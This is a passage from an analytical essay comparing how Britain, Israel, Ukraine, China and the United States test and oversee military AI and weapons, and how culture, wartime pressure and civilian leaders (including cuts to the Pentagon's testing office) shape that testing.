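Researchers could add a career risk by telling half of the officers, truthfully, that their commander would see their answers. If those officers accepted much shorter delays than the ones who answered anonymously, their answers would reflect pressure from above as well as private opinion. Before agreeing to take part, all participants would need to know that their commander might see their answers.

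The sample would have to be larger than in most existing studies. If each officer made one choice, researchers would need about 385 officers from each service to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% choosing to wait. They would need somewhat fewer if each officer made several choices. The sample should also include program managers and testers, because two offices in one service can differ a lot, as the Navy's did over carriers and torpedoes. Researchers could then compare each office's answers with the number of months it has delayed its programs for testing.

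## Do other countries' armed forces follow the same pattern?

The American services answer to one president and fight the same wars, so comparing them cannot show how much of their behavior comes from wartime pressure. Foreign armed forces differ more in culture and in the danger they face. Adamsky's *The Culture of Military Innovation* compares how the Soviet Union, the United States and Israel took up precision warfare, which combines sensors, computers and guided weapons to find and hit distant targets.

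The Soviet Union, the United States and Israel knew about similar technology but developed the weapons and the theory for using them in different orders. Soviet officers worked out a new theory of victory before their industry could supply the weapons. The United States developed weapons for about a decade without changing its ideas about war. Israel was the first to use the weapons in battle but the last to develop a theory. Adamsky traces these differences to national habits of thought, such as a Soviet taste for general theory and an Israeli preference for improvising. Crosbie (2010) places Adamsky's book in a line of research that uses culture, instead of rational calculation, to explain how a country's circumstances shape its military development.

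Each order suggests a different kind of testing. An army that starts from theory can say what a weapon must achieve before anyone builds it, but its officers may read every trial as support for the theory. An army that starts from weapons can verify that the weapons meet their specifications without knowing what it needs them for. An army that improvises soon learns whether a weapon is useful, but only after putting its soldiers and nearby civilians at risk.

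Resources and danger could have produced the same sequences without culture. Soviet industry lagged in microelectronics, and writing theory takes few resources. Israel fought major wars in 1973 and 1982 and used the weapons it had. Farley (2010), in *Sunday Book Review*, also points out that the countries are not independent observations. Soviet theorists were reacting to American weapons, Andrew Marshall's office in the Pentagon studied the Soviet theorists, and Israel bought many of its weapons from the United States.

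Four current cases are more directly relevant to testing. Israel and Ukraine have used AI in major wars, while Britain and China have had time to write about it before using it in one.

### Britain's rules

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, covers almost every British defense project that uses AI, from personnel software to weapons. Developers must define the places, conditions and tasks a system is built for. They must show that it works throughout that range, including at the edges, and behaves safely outside it. They must also set aside separate data for verification, which a separate team carries out. After an update, testers must check old behavior as well as new, because retraining can make a model lose abilities.

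The directive also requires operating limits. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

JSP 936 requires confidence in a system to match the risk of failure, but it does not specify a number of trials. A team replacing a person or an older machine may argue that the new system is at least as good. As with the pilots and the interceptor, that argument works only if somebody has measured the error rate of the person or machine being replaced.

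A project's risk rating determines who must approve it. The most serious cases go to one of the ministry's top civil servants or, exceptionally, to ministers, while individual commands can approve projects with moderate or minor risk. Teams base the rating on residual risk, the risk that remains if the planned safeguards work as intended. A team that is too optimistic about its safeguards can therefore rate its project low enough to avoid senior review. Outsiders can't check how teams arrive at the rating because the rating toolkit is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page that accompanies a set of military ethics cards.

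One clause requires defense organizations to "set an open and inclusive culture" in which people of any rank feel safe raising problems with an AI system. Research on dangerous technology recommends this protection for people who report errors. Whether junior officers believe they are protected will depend on how people who complained earlier were treated.

### How far Britain complies

The cover note to JSP 936 calls the directive "the aiming point or ideal end state". Teams that cannot yet comply are expected to understand the risk and plan how they will comply. Some safeguards, including independent ethics assurance for large projects, are only recommended.

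The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes the ministry's progress a year after it issued the directive. Seventeen organizations, including the three services, had each appointed a senior officer for responsible AI. These officers make sure that governance is in place but do not test or certify anything. The ministry judged its efforts to be "at a formative stage", and all the organizations said in their statements that their greatest difficulty was a shortage of qualified people. The published summary gives no test results and no case in which a poor result stopped a system.

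Other accounts point to technical and contractual gaps. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military flying, warned in *MAA RN 2025 04* that differences in how engineers verify AI may create safety risks that are hard to quantify. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) describes practical difficulties in applying the requirements of the directive, JSP 936. The directive requires users to monitor performance after fielding, but CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* reports that this duty has not yet been written into concrete contract terms. The ministry has since issued a handbook, which the law firm Burges Salmon reads as a guide to the evidence the ministry expects from suppliers.

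Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports that in January 2026 Britain's Ministry of Defence named 26 companies for Asgard, an Army program that links sensors, decision software and weapons. According to the UK Defence Journal, the Army planned to test the next version with a corps headquarters in the second quarter of 2026 and to deliver upgrades until 2029. A large test this early in the schedule is a good sign if a failure can delay the next upgrade.

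Almost two years after the ministry made verification compulsory on paper, *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) still listed mandatory testing among the safeguards Britain should invest in.

Factors other than culture can explain much of this. Britain faces no invasion, so it has time to write rules first. The government must answer to Parliament and reassure NATO allies, which gives it reason to publish them. Article 36 also obliges it to review new weapons. A shortage of experts would slow compliance even in a service that was eager to test. The gap between rules and practice also exists in the United States, where a congressional watchdog found in October 2026 that Pentagon projects do not always follow the department's AI guidelines closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

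Differences between the services within Britain might be better evidence about culture. In the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024), officials named the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency among the frontrunners in applying the directive. An early start by a submarine organization would fit the careful habits of the American submarine programs. But the Army has no such history, and starting early doesn't show how strict either organization was.

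### Israel's target recommendations

Most of what outsiders know about Israel's targeting software comes from anonymous soldiers. Human rights organizations and an independent United Nations commission accuse Israel of knowingly causing thousands of civilian deaths in Gaza. As Cole and Wilkinson describe the charge, Israel did this partly through a reported AI-assisted system called Lavender. Israel denies the allegations.

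In April 2024, the magazine +972 described Lavender, an Israeli military targeting system, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said it rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one point had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. By this account, Lavender recommended targets and people approved the strikes, so it was not an autonomous weapon.

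The officers described a test in which intelligence staff, about two weeks into the war, checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were correct. The army then approved wide use of the list. The sample was large enough to be informative, since if 270 of 300 names were correct, the true share was probably between 86% and 93%. The standard for approval was a more serious problem, because a 10% error rate would mean 3,700 of 37,000 people were wrongly marked. The staff could also check the software only against their own intelligence, which may have contained the same mistakes.

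The officers said the check before each strike often took about 20 seconds and mainly confirmed that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Such a check would catch a wrongly listed person only if that person was a woman, so it would hardly lower the error rate.

Israel's military replied that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently under international law and military orders. The two accounts conflict on how much independent examination took place. Records of the analysts' decisions could settle this, but none are public.

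The change in the army's practice over time is more useful evidence than its stated rules. The officers said that before October 2023, the army generally approved individual targets of this kind only if they were senior commanders, and only after checking each one at length. If that is right, the army relaxed its checks within weeks, much faster than a military culture changes. The Hamas attack of October 7 and the demand for targets that followed explain the change better than culture does. Culture may still have affected what the army relaxed. An organization used to improvising might accept a quick sample check where another would insist on a longer trial or keep the software out of targeting.

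Law explains less than culture does. Article 36, which requires legal reviews of new weapons, does not bind Israel, but its forces still have to distinguish civilians from fighters. A legal review of the software would not have set how long analysts should spend on each name.

### Combat as the test in Ukraine

Ukraine's defense ministry formally registers new weapons so that the armed forces can buy and use them, a procedure called codification. The ministry has shortened this procedure during the war, and units also get drones directly from workshops and volunteers, so much of the testing happens at the front.

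Officers in almost any military culture would be in a hurry to get software that guides a drone over the last stretch of an attack. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, often just before impact, and the software can then finish the attack. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that such software raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. A crew that once needed five to ten drones for each hit would then need fewer than two.

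Combat provides more trials than any peacetime range can. Ukraine's digital ministry said one battlefield system supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025, according to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office. At that rate, the 3,000 error-free strikes needed to show an error rate below 0.1% would take a day and a half.

That calculation requires someone to check what each strike hit. A count of successful strikes leaves out the failures, and an error rate of 0.1% would still mean two wrong targets a day, or about 730 a year. Ukraine's government awards units points for hits they confirm on video, which they exchange for more drones, but this gives crews no reason to document mistakes. The scheme could also reward error reports, which would be a simple way to use combat feedback to test safety.

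Russia has moved in the same direction. In 2024, *Understanding How to Scale and Accelerate the Adoption of Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Wyatt, Nicholson and colleagues) still described the systems that both sides used in the war in Ukraine as remotely operated. Cole and Wilkinson write that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented deaths of this kind in the war.

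If the Russian and Ukrainian armies have different cultures but end up with similar weapons, that counts against a cultural explanation. But both armies grew out of the Soviet one, so their cultures may not differ enough for a good test. Ukraine's small workshops and volunteer networks do contrast with Russia's more centralized command, and it would help to know which side withdraws a faulty drone sooner.

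### Chinese worries about unreliable AI

China has published nothing as detailed as JSP 936. Its clearest public statements are diplomatic. In papers for United Nations talks in 2018 and 2022, it described the autonomous weapons it considers unacceptable. These weapons are lethal and indiscriminate, act without human intervention throughout, cannot be stopped once started, and can learn to do things people did not expect. If a weapon must have all these traits to be unacceptable, one with an off switch is acceptable, so China could support a ban without giving up much.

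Chinese specialists raise more practical worries when they write for one another. In 2024, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles whose writers worried about poor military data, vulnerable networks and AI that commanders could not trust or explain. The articles are good evidence that people in and around the Chinese military recognize these problems, but weak evidence of how the military tests weapons. Researchers who want funding also have reason to emphasize unsolved problems.

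Communist Party control of the armed forces could lead to tight limits on how autonomous weapons operate, because leaders who want to make the important decisions themselves will probably dislike a weapon that chooses its own targets. However, leaders who distrust junior officers may prefer software, which does not disobey for political reasons. Centralized command therefore predicts limits on machines only if leaders distrust the machines more than the officers.

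The effect on error reporting looks easier to predict. An officer who reports a failed trial to a superior who has promised success risks his career, and in a centralized system few people outside the chain of command can take up the complaint. But Chinese commanders don't hide all bad news. In 2014, visiting brigades lost six of seven mock battles against a standing opposing force at the Zhurihe training base in Inner Mongolia, and the military press reported it. This is encouraging, given the earlier predictor about realistic trials.

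But senior leaders had ordered that candor, and the losing brigades were not criticizing anything the leaders valued. Candor would be harder for a tester who finds a serious fault in a weapon the leadership has already shown off in a parade. Secrecy makes it impossible to say how often this happens, or whether China has more trouble with it than the US Navy had with its torpedoes.

Peace and secrecy could explain most of the Chinese pattern. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its specialists have had time to worry and little combat data. China also does not discuss its trials publicly, so its testing could as easily be good as bad.

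### Does war erase the differences?

The best way to isolate the effect of wartime pressure is to follow one armed force as the pressure changes, since its culture stays roughly the same. Israel before and after October 2023 is one example, if the officers' account is accurate, but Australia is better documented. In 2005 and 2006, with its forces deployed abroad, Australia abandoned part of its long-term drone plan. Wyatt and colleagues report that it bought six Skylark drones directly from the manufacturer and had them ready within 12 months. It also got the larger ScanEagle into operation in less than a year, while the capability it had planned was still years away.

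Quick purchases could still be based on evidence. The US Marines already used the ScanEagle, and when the Australian air force later leased the Heron drone, it could draw on Canada's experience. These aircraft were unarmed, so the example shows that pressure speeds adoption but is weak evidence of how a service treats the risk of attacking the wrong person.

Wyatt and colleagues compare countries by threat, resources, organization, public acceptance and the ability to develop ways of using the technology. Any two countries therefore differ in many ways besides military culture. Horowitz's point about money and organizational capacity also applies here, since Ukraine could not have run Britain's approval process in 2022 even if its officers had wanted to.

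| Comparison | What stays similar | What differs | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, planned and urgent purchases | The armed force | Operational demand | Drones arrived years ahead of plan | Pressure |
| Israel before and during the Gaza war | The armed force | Scale of the war | Checks on individual targets reportedly became much shorter | Pressure |
| Israel and Ukraine | A major war | Culture, enemy and task | Both relied on new software early; Israel reportedly sampled its results first | Mostly pressure |
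| Britain and the United States | Wealth, alliance and technology | Military traditions | Both wrote detailed guidance and have not fully followed it | Shared limits on staff and money |
| Britain and China | No recent war for survival | Political system | Both write about human control; Britain publishes its shortcomings | Politics, law or culture |

None of these pairs clearly supports the cultural explanation. Israel and Ukraine come closest, because both were at war but reportedly checked their software in different ways. But their tasks also differed, which could explain the difference in checking. Analysts in an office can sample a list of names, while a drone crew sees its target on a screen for seconds.

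Britain also shows that a distant war can put pressure on armed forces to change. In July 2026 a minister cited lessons from Ukraine when explaining plans to spend over £5 billion on autonomous systems in four years, according to UK Parliament (2026). A month later, *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, published by the British defense research institute RUSI, urged European forces to change their culture and delegate more authority to attack targets faster, while keeping legal safeguards. If a war elsewhere can lead officers to revise their culture, then culture is partly a result of threat and not a separate cause.

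Even so, similar behavior in wartime can hide a lasting difference. Suppose one service normally runs 300 trials of a weapon and another runs 100, and each cuts its trials by four fifths in wartime, to 60 and 20. The services seem to converge because the gap shrinks from 200 trials to 40, but the first still runs three times as many. If no trial fails, the first service could show before the war that the weapon's failure rate was below about 1%, and the second that it was below about 3%. In wartime these limits rise to about 5% and 14%, so the gap between them grows from 2 percentage points to 9.

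Nobody can make this calculation for the four countries, because none of them publishes how many trials its weapons went through, who ran them or which ones failed. Britain publishes rules and a summary of its own compliance. The evidence on Israel is mainly anonymous accounts and official denials, and Ukraine's figures come from a government that needs foreign support. The evidence on China comes from diplomatic papers and journal articles.

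An August 2026 agreement may make it easier to compare countries. Cole and Wilkinson report that Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data. JSP 936 requires British teams to establish where such data came from and show that the resulting system works in its intended setting. Ukraine and Britain face such different levels of threat that a difference in how they test would prove little. But if several NATO members at peace receive the same software, researchers could compare how many trials each one requires before fielding it, and threat would explain much less of the difference.

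## Can civilian leaders and laws make a military test more, or less?

Elected officials and their appointees can overrule a service on what it buys, how it tests and who may fire weapons. If they often do, a service's culture should matter less than what those civilians want. Posen thought civilian intervention was the main cause of military change. The United States is a useful case for checking this because its civilian leaders have both imposed tests and limits on reluctant services and removed them.

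### Locks on nuclear weapons

By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe, under American guard. Members of a congressional committee toured the bases that winter and found that in some places a single American sentry with a rifle stood between an allied pilot and an American bomb. Engineers at Sandia, a weapons laboratory, were already working on a lock that would disable a weapon until someone entered a code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks, called permissive action links, for the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO.

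Some officers objected that a lock might fail, or that the code might not arrive in time. Kennedy's order took effect anyway, because a lock works whether or not the crew agrees with it. Only a written order restrained the U-boat captains of 1939, and it conflicted with their training.

A lock depends on whoever sets the code. Bruce Blair, a former Air Force missile officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros and left them that way until 1977. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used such a code. If Blair was right, the command formally obeyed the rule for years while defeating its purpose. Civilians also exempted the Navy's submarine missiles from such locks during the Cold War, partly because a submarine might lose contact with its commanders.

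### Firing at the Bradley

In the 1980s, civilians forced the Army to test the Bradley, a vehicle that carries infantry into battle. Colonel James Burton, an Air Force officer working for the secretary of defense, wanted to fire Soviet-style weapons at Bradleys loaded with fuel and ammunition, as they would be in combat. The Army preferred to fire at parts of the vehicle and estimate the rest with computer models.

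The Army had some good reasons. A full test could destroy an expensive vehicle, and a few shots cannot measure how often a hit would kill the crew. But they can reveal a hazard that the model leaves out, much as a few live torpedo tests would have exposed the Mark 14's faulty exploders.

In his memoir *The Pentagon Wars* (1993), Burton accused the Army of making early tests of the Bradley easier, for example by filling its fuel tanks with water. By his account, the Air Force tried to transfer him to Alaska, and he stayed only because members of Congress objected. He retired in 1986 when the Air Force ordered another move. His critics reply that the Bradley was not designed to survive anti-tank weapons, so a test in which it burned proved little.

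In 1986 Congress required realistic live-fire tests of such vehicles before full production, although the secretary of defense can waive the tests. The Army later added armor and liners that catch flying fragments. Burton succeeded because he had allies outside the chain of command, which Jaffe and Hawley lacked when they warned about Aegis and Patriot.

### Congress creates a test office

Congress had already created DOT&E in 1983. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) to the Pentagon traces the decision to scandals over weak operational testing, including M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The Senate approved the office by 91 votes to 5. Its director reports to both the secretary of defense and Congress and, according to Breaking Defense, gives lawmakers an annual report on major weapons programs.

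The Pentagon had opposed the idea, and the first director did not take office until 1985. That August, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled the Sergeant York after it did badly in operational tests. The Army had wanted the gun, so this is a clear case of poor test results stopping a weapon. But the decision was Weinberger's, because DOT&E can only report that a weapon failed, as it did with the Predator, and someone else has to act on the report.

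### How much did Hegseth cut?

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop every function the law did not require. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), limited the office to 30 civilian and 15 military posts and ended contractor support within seven days. Hegseth wrote that redundant work was slowing the delivery of weapons and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

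Published figures for the size of the cut vary because they count different things. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) gives the number of civilian posts the office was authorized to fill. *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (Military Times, 2025) gives the number of people who worked there. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, gives a third count in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

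| What the figure counts | Before | Ordered level | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian posts, from Scanlon | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Authorized civilian posts, from GAO's table by area of warfare | 89 | 30 | 66% |
| Civilians at work, from Military Times | 82 | 30 | 63% |
| Civilian and military staff at work, from Military Times | 94 | 45 | 52% |

The counts of 89 posts and 82 people are consistent if seven posts were vacant. Scanlon and Senator Warren's office both take 126 from GAO, and it is not clear why that number is so much higher than 89. By any of these counts, the office lost more than half its staff or posts.

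DOT&E then regained some of its lost posts, and by January 2026 it had 45 authorized civilian posts. The group covering space and strategic weapons was back to nine of its original 14, but the group covering land warfare, which would normally include most Army drones, had five of 19.

The memo also ordered staffing levels that would raise military officers' share of the testing office's staff from about 13% to a third. These officers usually return to their services for their next job, so they have more reason than civilians to avoid offending those services. DOT&E also lost its senior civilian deputies, who had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programs, according to GAO findings quoted in the letter from Senator Warren's office. A civilian leader had therefore lowered the rank and probably the independence of testers, one of the six cultural predictors,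 without changing what officers believed.

### What the office stopped watching

DOT&E's oversight list had between 237 and 266 programs from fiscal 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Based on GAO's table, the office had about three programs per authorized civilian post before the staff cuts. With 173 programs, it had almost six per post at the ordered staffing level and almost four after staffing partly recovered. These ratios understate the workload because some posts are administrative. GAO says several factors contributed to the shorter list, so the staff cuts may not explain all of it.

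The list includes few of the Pentagon's fastest programs. The middle tier of acquisition lets programs build prototypes and field weapons without some of the usual steps. As of February 2026, DOT&E oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, or about 14%, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of them. Without an earlier count, it is hard to say how much the cuts contributed to the low share. The law also does not explicitly require DOT&E to oversee these programs, and GAO suggested that Congress consider whether it should.

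The remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programs, including some outside their expertise. The end of contractor support also cut off their access to test data for about two months. They worried that weapons would reach troops with faults nobody had recorded, and that the services could use the fast track to avoid required tests.

These warnings come from people with an interest in a larger office, and the published findings include no example of a weapon that failed because of the cuts. The services' own test teams still run the trials, but the independent check on those teams has shrunk. That check mattered for the Predator because the Air Force's testers were more lenient than DOT&E.

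### Withdrawing the public reports

In the summer of 2026 the Pentagon removed 25 years of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from its public website. Readers now need a government access card. The office's director, Amy Henninger, ordered the change, which took effect on July 30, according to *Пентагон удалил рассекреченные данные о военных испытаниях за 25 лет* (Теляшев, 2026), a Russian state broadcaster's summary of a Bloomberg story. Pentagon officials reportedly feared that adversaries would use AI to combine scattered details into a picture of American weaknesses.

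The fear is reasonable, because software can compare thousands of pages much faster than an analyst can. But restricting the old reports keeps little from a determined adversary, since they had been public for years and the watchdog group POGO (2026) has put copies in its own archive. Withholding future reports would hide more from adversaries, but also from taxpayers, outside engineers and the soldiers who will use the weapons.

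Terrill (2026) recounts in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, demanded an explanation. They pointed to a law under which the director must send Congress an unclassified version of any restricted report, with no controls on who may read it. The law guarantees Congress a copy, but it is less clear that it requires posting that copy on a public website.

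### The case for accepting more risk

Hegseth explained his wider policy in a November 2025 speech, transcribed in Rev's *Hegseth at National War College*. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said. In other words, the Pentagon should accept more risk of buying something flawed so that troops face less risk of fighting without it. He argued that an "85% solution" now is far better than a perfect one that never finishes testing. He cited the process for setting requirements, which often took more than 300 days to approve a document. He also promised to remove "excessive testing oversight".

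The argument is strongest in a war, as a simple comparison shows. Let c be the harm from going without a weapon for one month, D the length of a test in months, q the chance that the test would find a serious fault, and H the harm that fault would do in the field. Testing first is better when

qH > cD

Suppose a weapon would save five soldiers a month and testing it takes six months, so 30 soldiers would die during the wait. If there is a 20% chance of a fault that would kill 100 people, testing saves 20 lives on average, and it is better to field the weapon at once. Testing first is better in peacetime, when waiting leads to almost no deaths. It is also better in wartime if the test takes one month, because only five soldiers would die during the wait.

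It is hard to know q and H before the test. Officials who want the weapon may guess low and may leave civilians out of H.

An "85% solution" can also mean either a drone that lacks a planned feature or one that works 85% of the time. Crews know when a feature is missing and can work around it, but somebody has to measure how often a drone works. That testing need not take long, because 19 successes in a row would show with 95% confidence that the drone works at least 85% of the time. An 85% success rate would be unacceptable for telling an ambulance from a military truck.

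Specialists outside the Pentagon accept much of Hegseth's case. In *Time to Accept Risk in Defense Acquisitions*, Dumbacher, Horowitz and Kahn call the reforms overdue and consider falling behind China a greater danger than overspending. But they warn that the reforms will fail if they undermine the tests that show whether new weapons work.

### Modernizing tests without gutting them

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, makes the most detailed argument for a middle course. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, wants the Pentagon to adopt AI faster but opposes deep cuts to its testing capacity. He recommends clear minimum standards and more money for test sites and for teams that attack a system to find its weaknesses. He thinks the amount of testing should depend on the weapon. Units can try cheap drones in the field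 and update them quickly, while an autonomous fighter aircraft may need years of evaluation.

His examples support both sides of the dispute. The Navy's MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, first flew about a year after its 2012 contract but was not cleared for operations until 2019. It had several accidents in 2020, and the Navy decided to retire it in 2024. Six years of assessment had slowed the program and still not produced a lasting weapon. By contrast, the THAAD missile defense system failed its tests for years in the 1990s, and its manufacturer blamed rushed development and poor quality control. The Army did not field it until 2008.

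Fielding weapons quickly has also worked. In the summer of 2025, SpektreWorks, a small company, won a $30 million contract for a cheap attack drone called LUCAS, which was in combat against Iran less than a year later. But the Switchblade, another drone that the Pentagon fielded quickly, did poorly in Ukraine because early tests had not prepared it for heavy jamming.

Ukraine has cut its approval process for unmanned systems from a year or two to as little as two weeks. One soldier told Steckler that if a system goes bad, "we simply stop using it." This approach suits cheap weapons whose failures the crew can see.

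Steckler's best argument may be that weak testing slows adoption. In 2024, during fighting with Houthi forces in Yemen, the captain of an American warship delayed an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. West Point cadets likewise gave more weight to a well-tested adviser. If officers generally behave this way, a secretary who cuts testing may get weapons to units sooner, but the units may not use them. One captain's decision is weak evidence for that, and Steckler attributes the delay to a lack of doctrine and training rather than a lack of testing.

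The existing system also had faults. In December 2025 GAO found that Pentagon test policies largely left out good practices such as involving testers early, a gap that resembles Ding's waterfall problem. According to the letter from Senator Warren's office, the Pentagon had acted on none of GAO's 13 recommendations by August 2026. Cutting the test staff does not by itself shorten D in the comparison above, but involving testers earlier would, and testing would then be worthwhile more often.

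### Refusing a supplier's limits

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, can look like more evidence that civilian leaders discourage testing. Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) adds in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that a California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August, ruling that the government was retaliating against the company for its speech.

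The dispute is about who sets operating limits. A government can reject a supplier's limits and still test the system thoroughly, then impose limits of its own, or it can accept every limit in a contract and never check whether the software obeys them. There is a serious democratic argument that elected officials, not a company, should set these limits, and a serious argument that a company need not sell a product for uses it considers unsafe.

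One of the government's arguments, that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, does bear on testing. The appeals court's majority accepted this argument. If a supplier can change a model after delivery, the Pentagon should retest each version, regardless of who makes it or what that company thinks of autonomous weapons.

How the Pentagon handles competing models will be better evidence of its willingness to test. According to Steckler, an intelligence official credits Claude with helping Maven, the military's main targeting software, process 5,000 targets a day instead of 1,000. If another company's model takes over that job, the Pentagon could measure the new model's errors on the same targets before commanders rely on it. Refusing Anthropic's terms does not show an unwillingness to test, but skipping that comparison would.

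### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous and robotic weapons. A Senate committee had proposed a similar command under a four-star general in June (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). In July, Hegseth had also created a position to manage unmanned systems, reporting directly to the Pentagon's leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*).

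The Autonomous Warfare Command is to have "service-like authorities", which generally means it could buy some equipment and prepare forces itself, as Special Operations Command does. Hegseth also wants new career paths for what he calls autonomous warfighters, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Each service will set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

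*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that set the command's schedule. The services were to receive instructions on robotics careers by December 4, and the Pentagon is to nominate a commander by January 7, 2027. The command should begin operating by October 1, 2027. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the secretary may delegate authorities he already has. The approved mission is to work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable unmanned weapons. Testing does not appear in the mission or in the deadlines Vincent lists.

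Because the command does not exist yet, anyone can write down predictions before seeing its record, which was impossible for the historical cases.

| Predictor | What the Pentagon has announced | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity fit | A command whose whole purpose is unmanned warfare | It tests its own weapons leniently | It rejects a drone it wanted after a poor test |
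| Treatment of people who report errors | Nothing specific | None until careers show a pattern | Not applicable yet |
| Rank, careers and independence of testers | Buying and operations under one commander; a smaller DOT&E | Few test results delay a weapon | Outside testers get the raw data and stop a delivery |
| Trust in the operator or the system | New specialists in operating robots | Unclear, since specialists may trust machines more or know their faults better | Not applicable yet |
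| Habit of realistic trials | Operators and engineers working together in short cycles | Good tests of effectiveness, weak counts of wrong targets | It records and publishes errors against civilians and friendly troops |
| Speed against assurance | A one-year sprint and a mission to build "rapidly" | It shortens tests when programs run late | It postpones deliveries to finish tests |

The prediction about identity fit follows from Rosen's account of promotion, because officers who build careers in the new specialty will depend on the success of its weapons, much as the Bureau of Ordnance depended on the success of the Mark 14 torpedo.

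The opposite prediction is also reasonable. Hegseth wants operators and engineers to work closely together, as Ding recommends. A command that buys from many companies can also drop a bad drone without embarrassment, as the Bureau of Aeronautics could with aircraft. If the command keeps several suppliers competing, it may test more honestly than its mission suggests.

The most informative case will be the first time a weapon that the command badly wants fails a test. Researchers should record whether the command then changed the criteria, how long it delayed delivery and whether it tightened the operating limits. Cancelling one weapon because it failed a test would weaken the prediction of leniency, though not refute it. Several deliveries after failed or missing tests would support the prediction, but only if the services had handled similar drones more strictly at the same time.

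Even if the prediction is correct, the cultural explanation has a problem. Civilians are choosing this command's mission, first leaders and career paths, so any culture it develops will partly reflect what they wanted. Congress did something similar in the 1920s when it required the commanders of aircraft carriers to be aviators. Civilian control then works partly through culture, so it makes little sense to ask which of them explains more.

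### Do rules hold when the culture opposes them?

Hegseth's speech contains a theory of culture much like the one scholars use. He said the Pentagon's process had produced a risk-averse culture, that people adapted to it to succeed, and that each reinforced the other. He also revealed that his opening words came almost verbatim from a speech Donald Rumsfeld gave as secretary of defense on September 10, 2001. Hegseth blames the wars that followed for interrupting Rumsfeld's reforms, but the repetition is also what one would expect if secretaries find it hard to change how the institution works.

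Rules that leave room for interpretation, such as Directive 3000.09's requirement for "appropriate" human judgment, seem easiest to weaken. A requirement to fire a real warhead at a loaded vehicle leaves less room, and a lock leaves even less, although officers may have found a way around locks too.

A rule also needs people to enforce it. The law that created DOT&E was still in force after May 2025, but the office had far fewer people to carry it out. Congress responded in the 2026 defense act by requiring the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job. Warren and Norcross argue that the Pentagon has not complied, which would mean that the new requirement also lacks enforcement.

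"Civilian control" is therefore too broad to predict anything by itself. Congress and the secretary are both civilian authorities, but in this case Congress wanted more independent testing and the secretary wanted less. A useful version of the theory has to specify which civilians have power over a program, what they want and how long they will stay in office. Otherwise it can explain any outcome, which is the objection critics raise to cultural explanations.

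The cuts offer an unusually good way to compare the two explanations, because they reduced outside oversight of every American service at about the same time. Suppose that two services each ran 300 trials of a typical weapon before May 2025. If both now run about 100, oversight had probably kept the number up. If one still runs 280 and the other runs 90, something inside the services must explain the difference, and culture is a good candidate. If culture is the cause, the service that runs 280 should have the stronger record of protecting independent testers and people who report errors.

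Researchers would have to allow for the war with Iran, different weapons and any cuts the services made to their own test staffs. They would also need the number of trials for each weapon before and after the change. POGO's archive of older annual reports can supply some of the earlier counts, but most of the later ones are now in documents that the public can't read.
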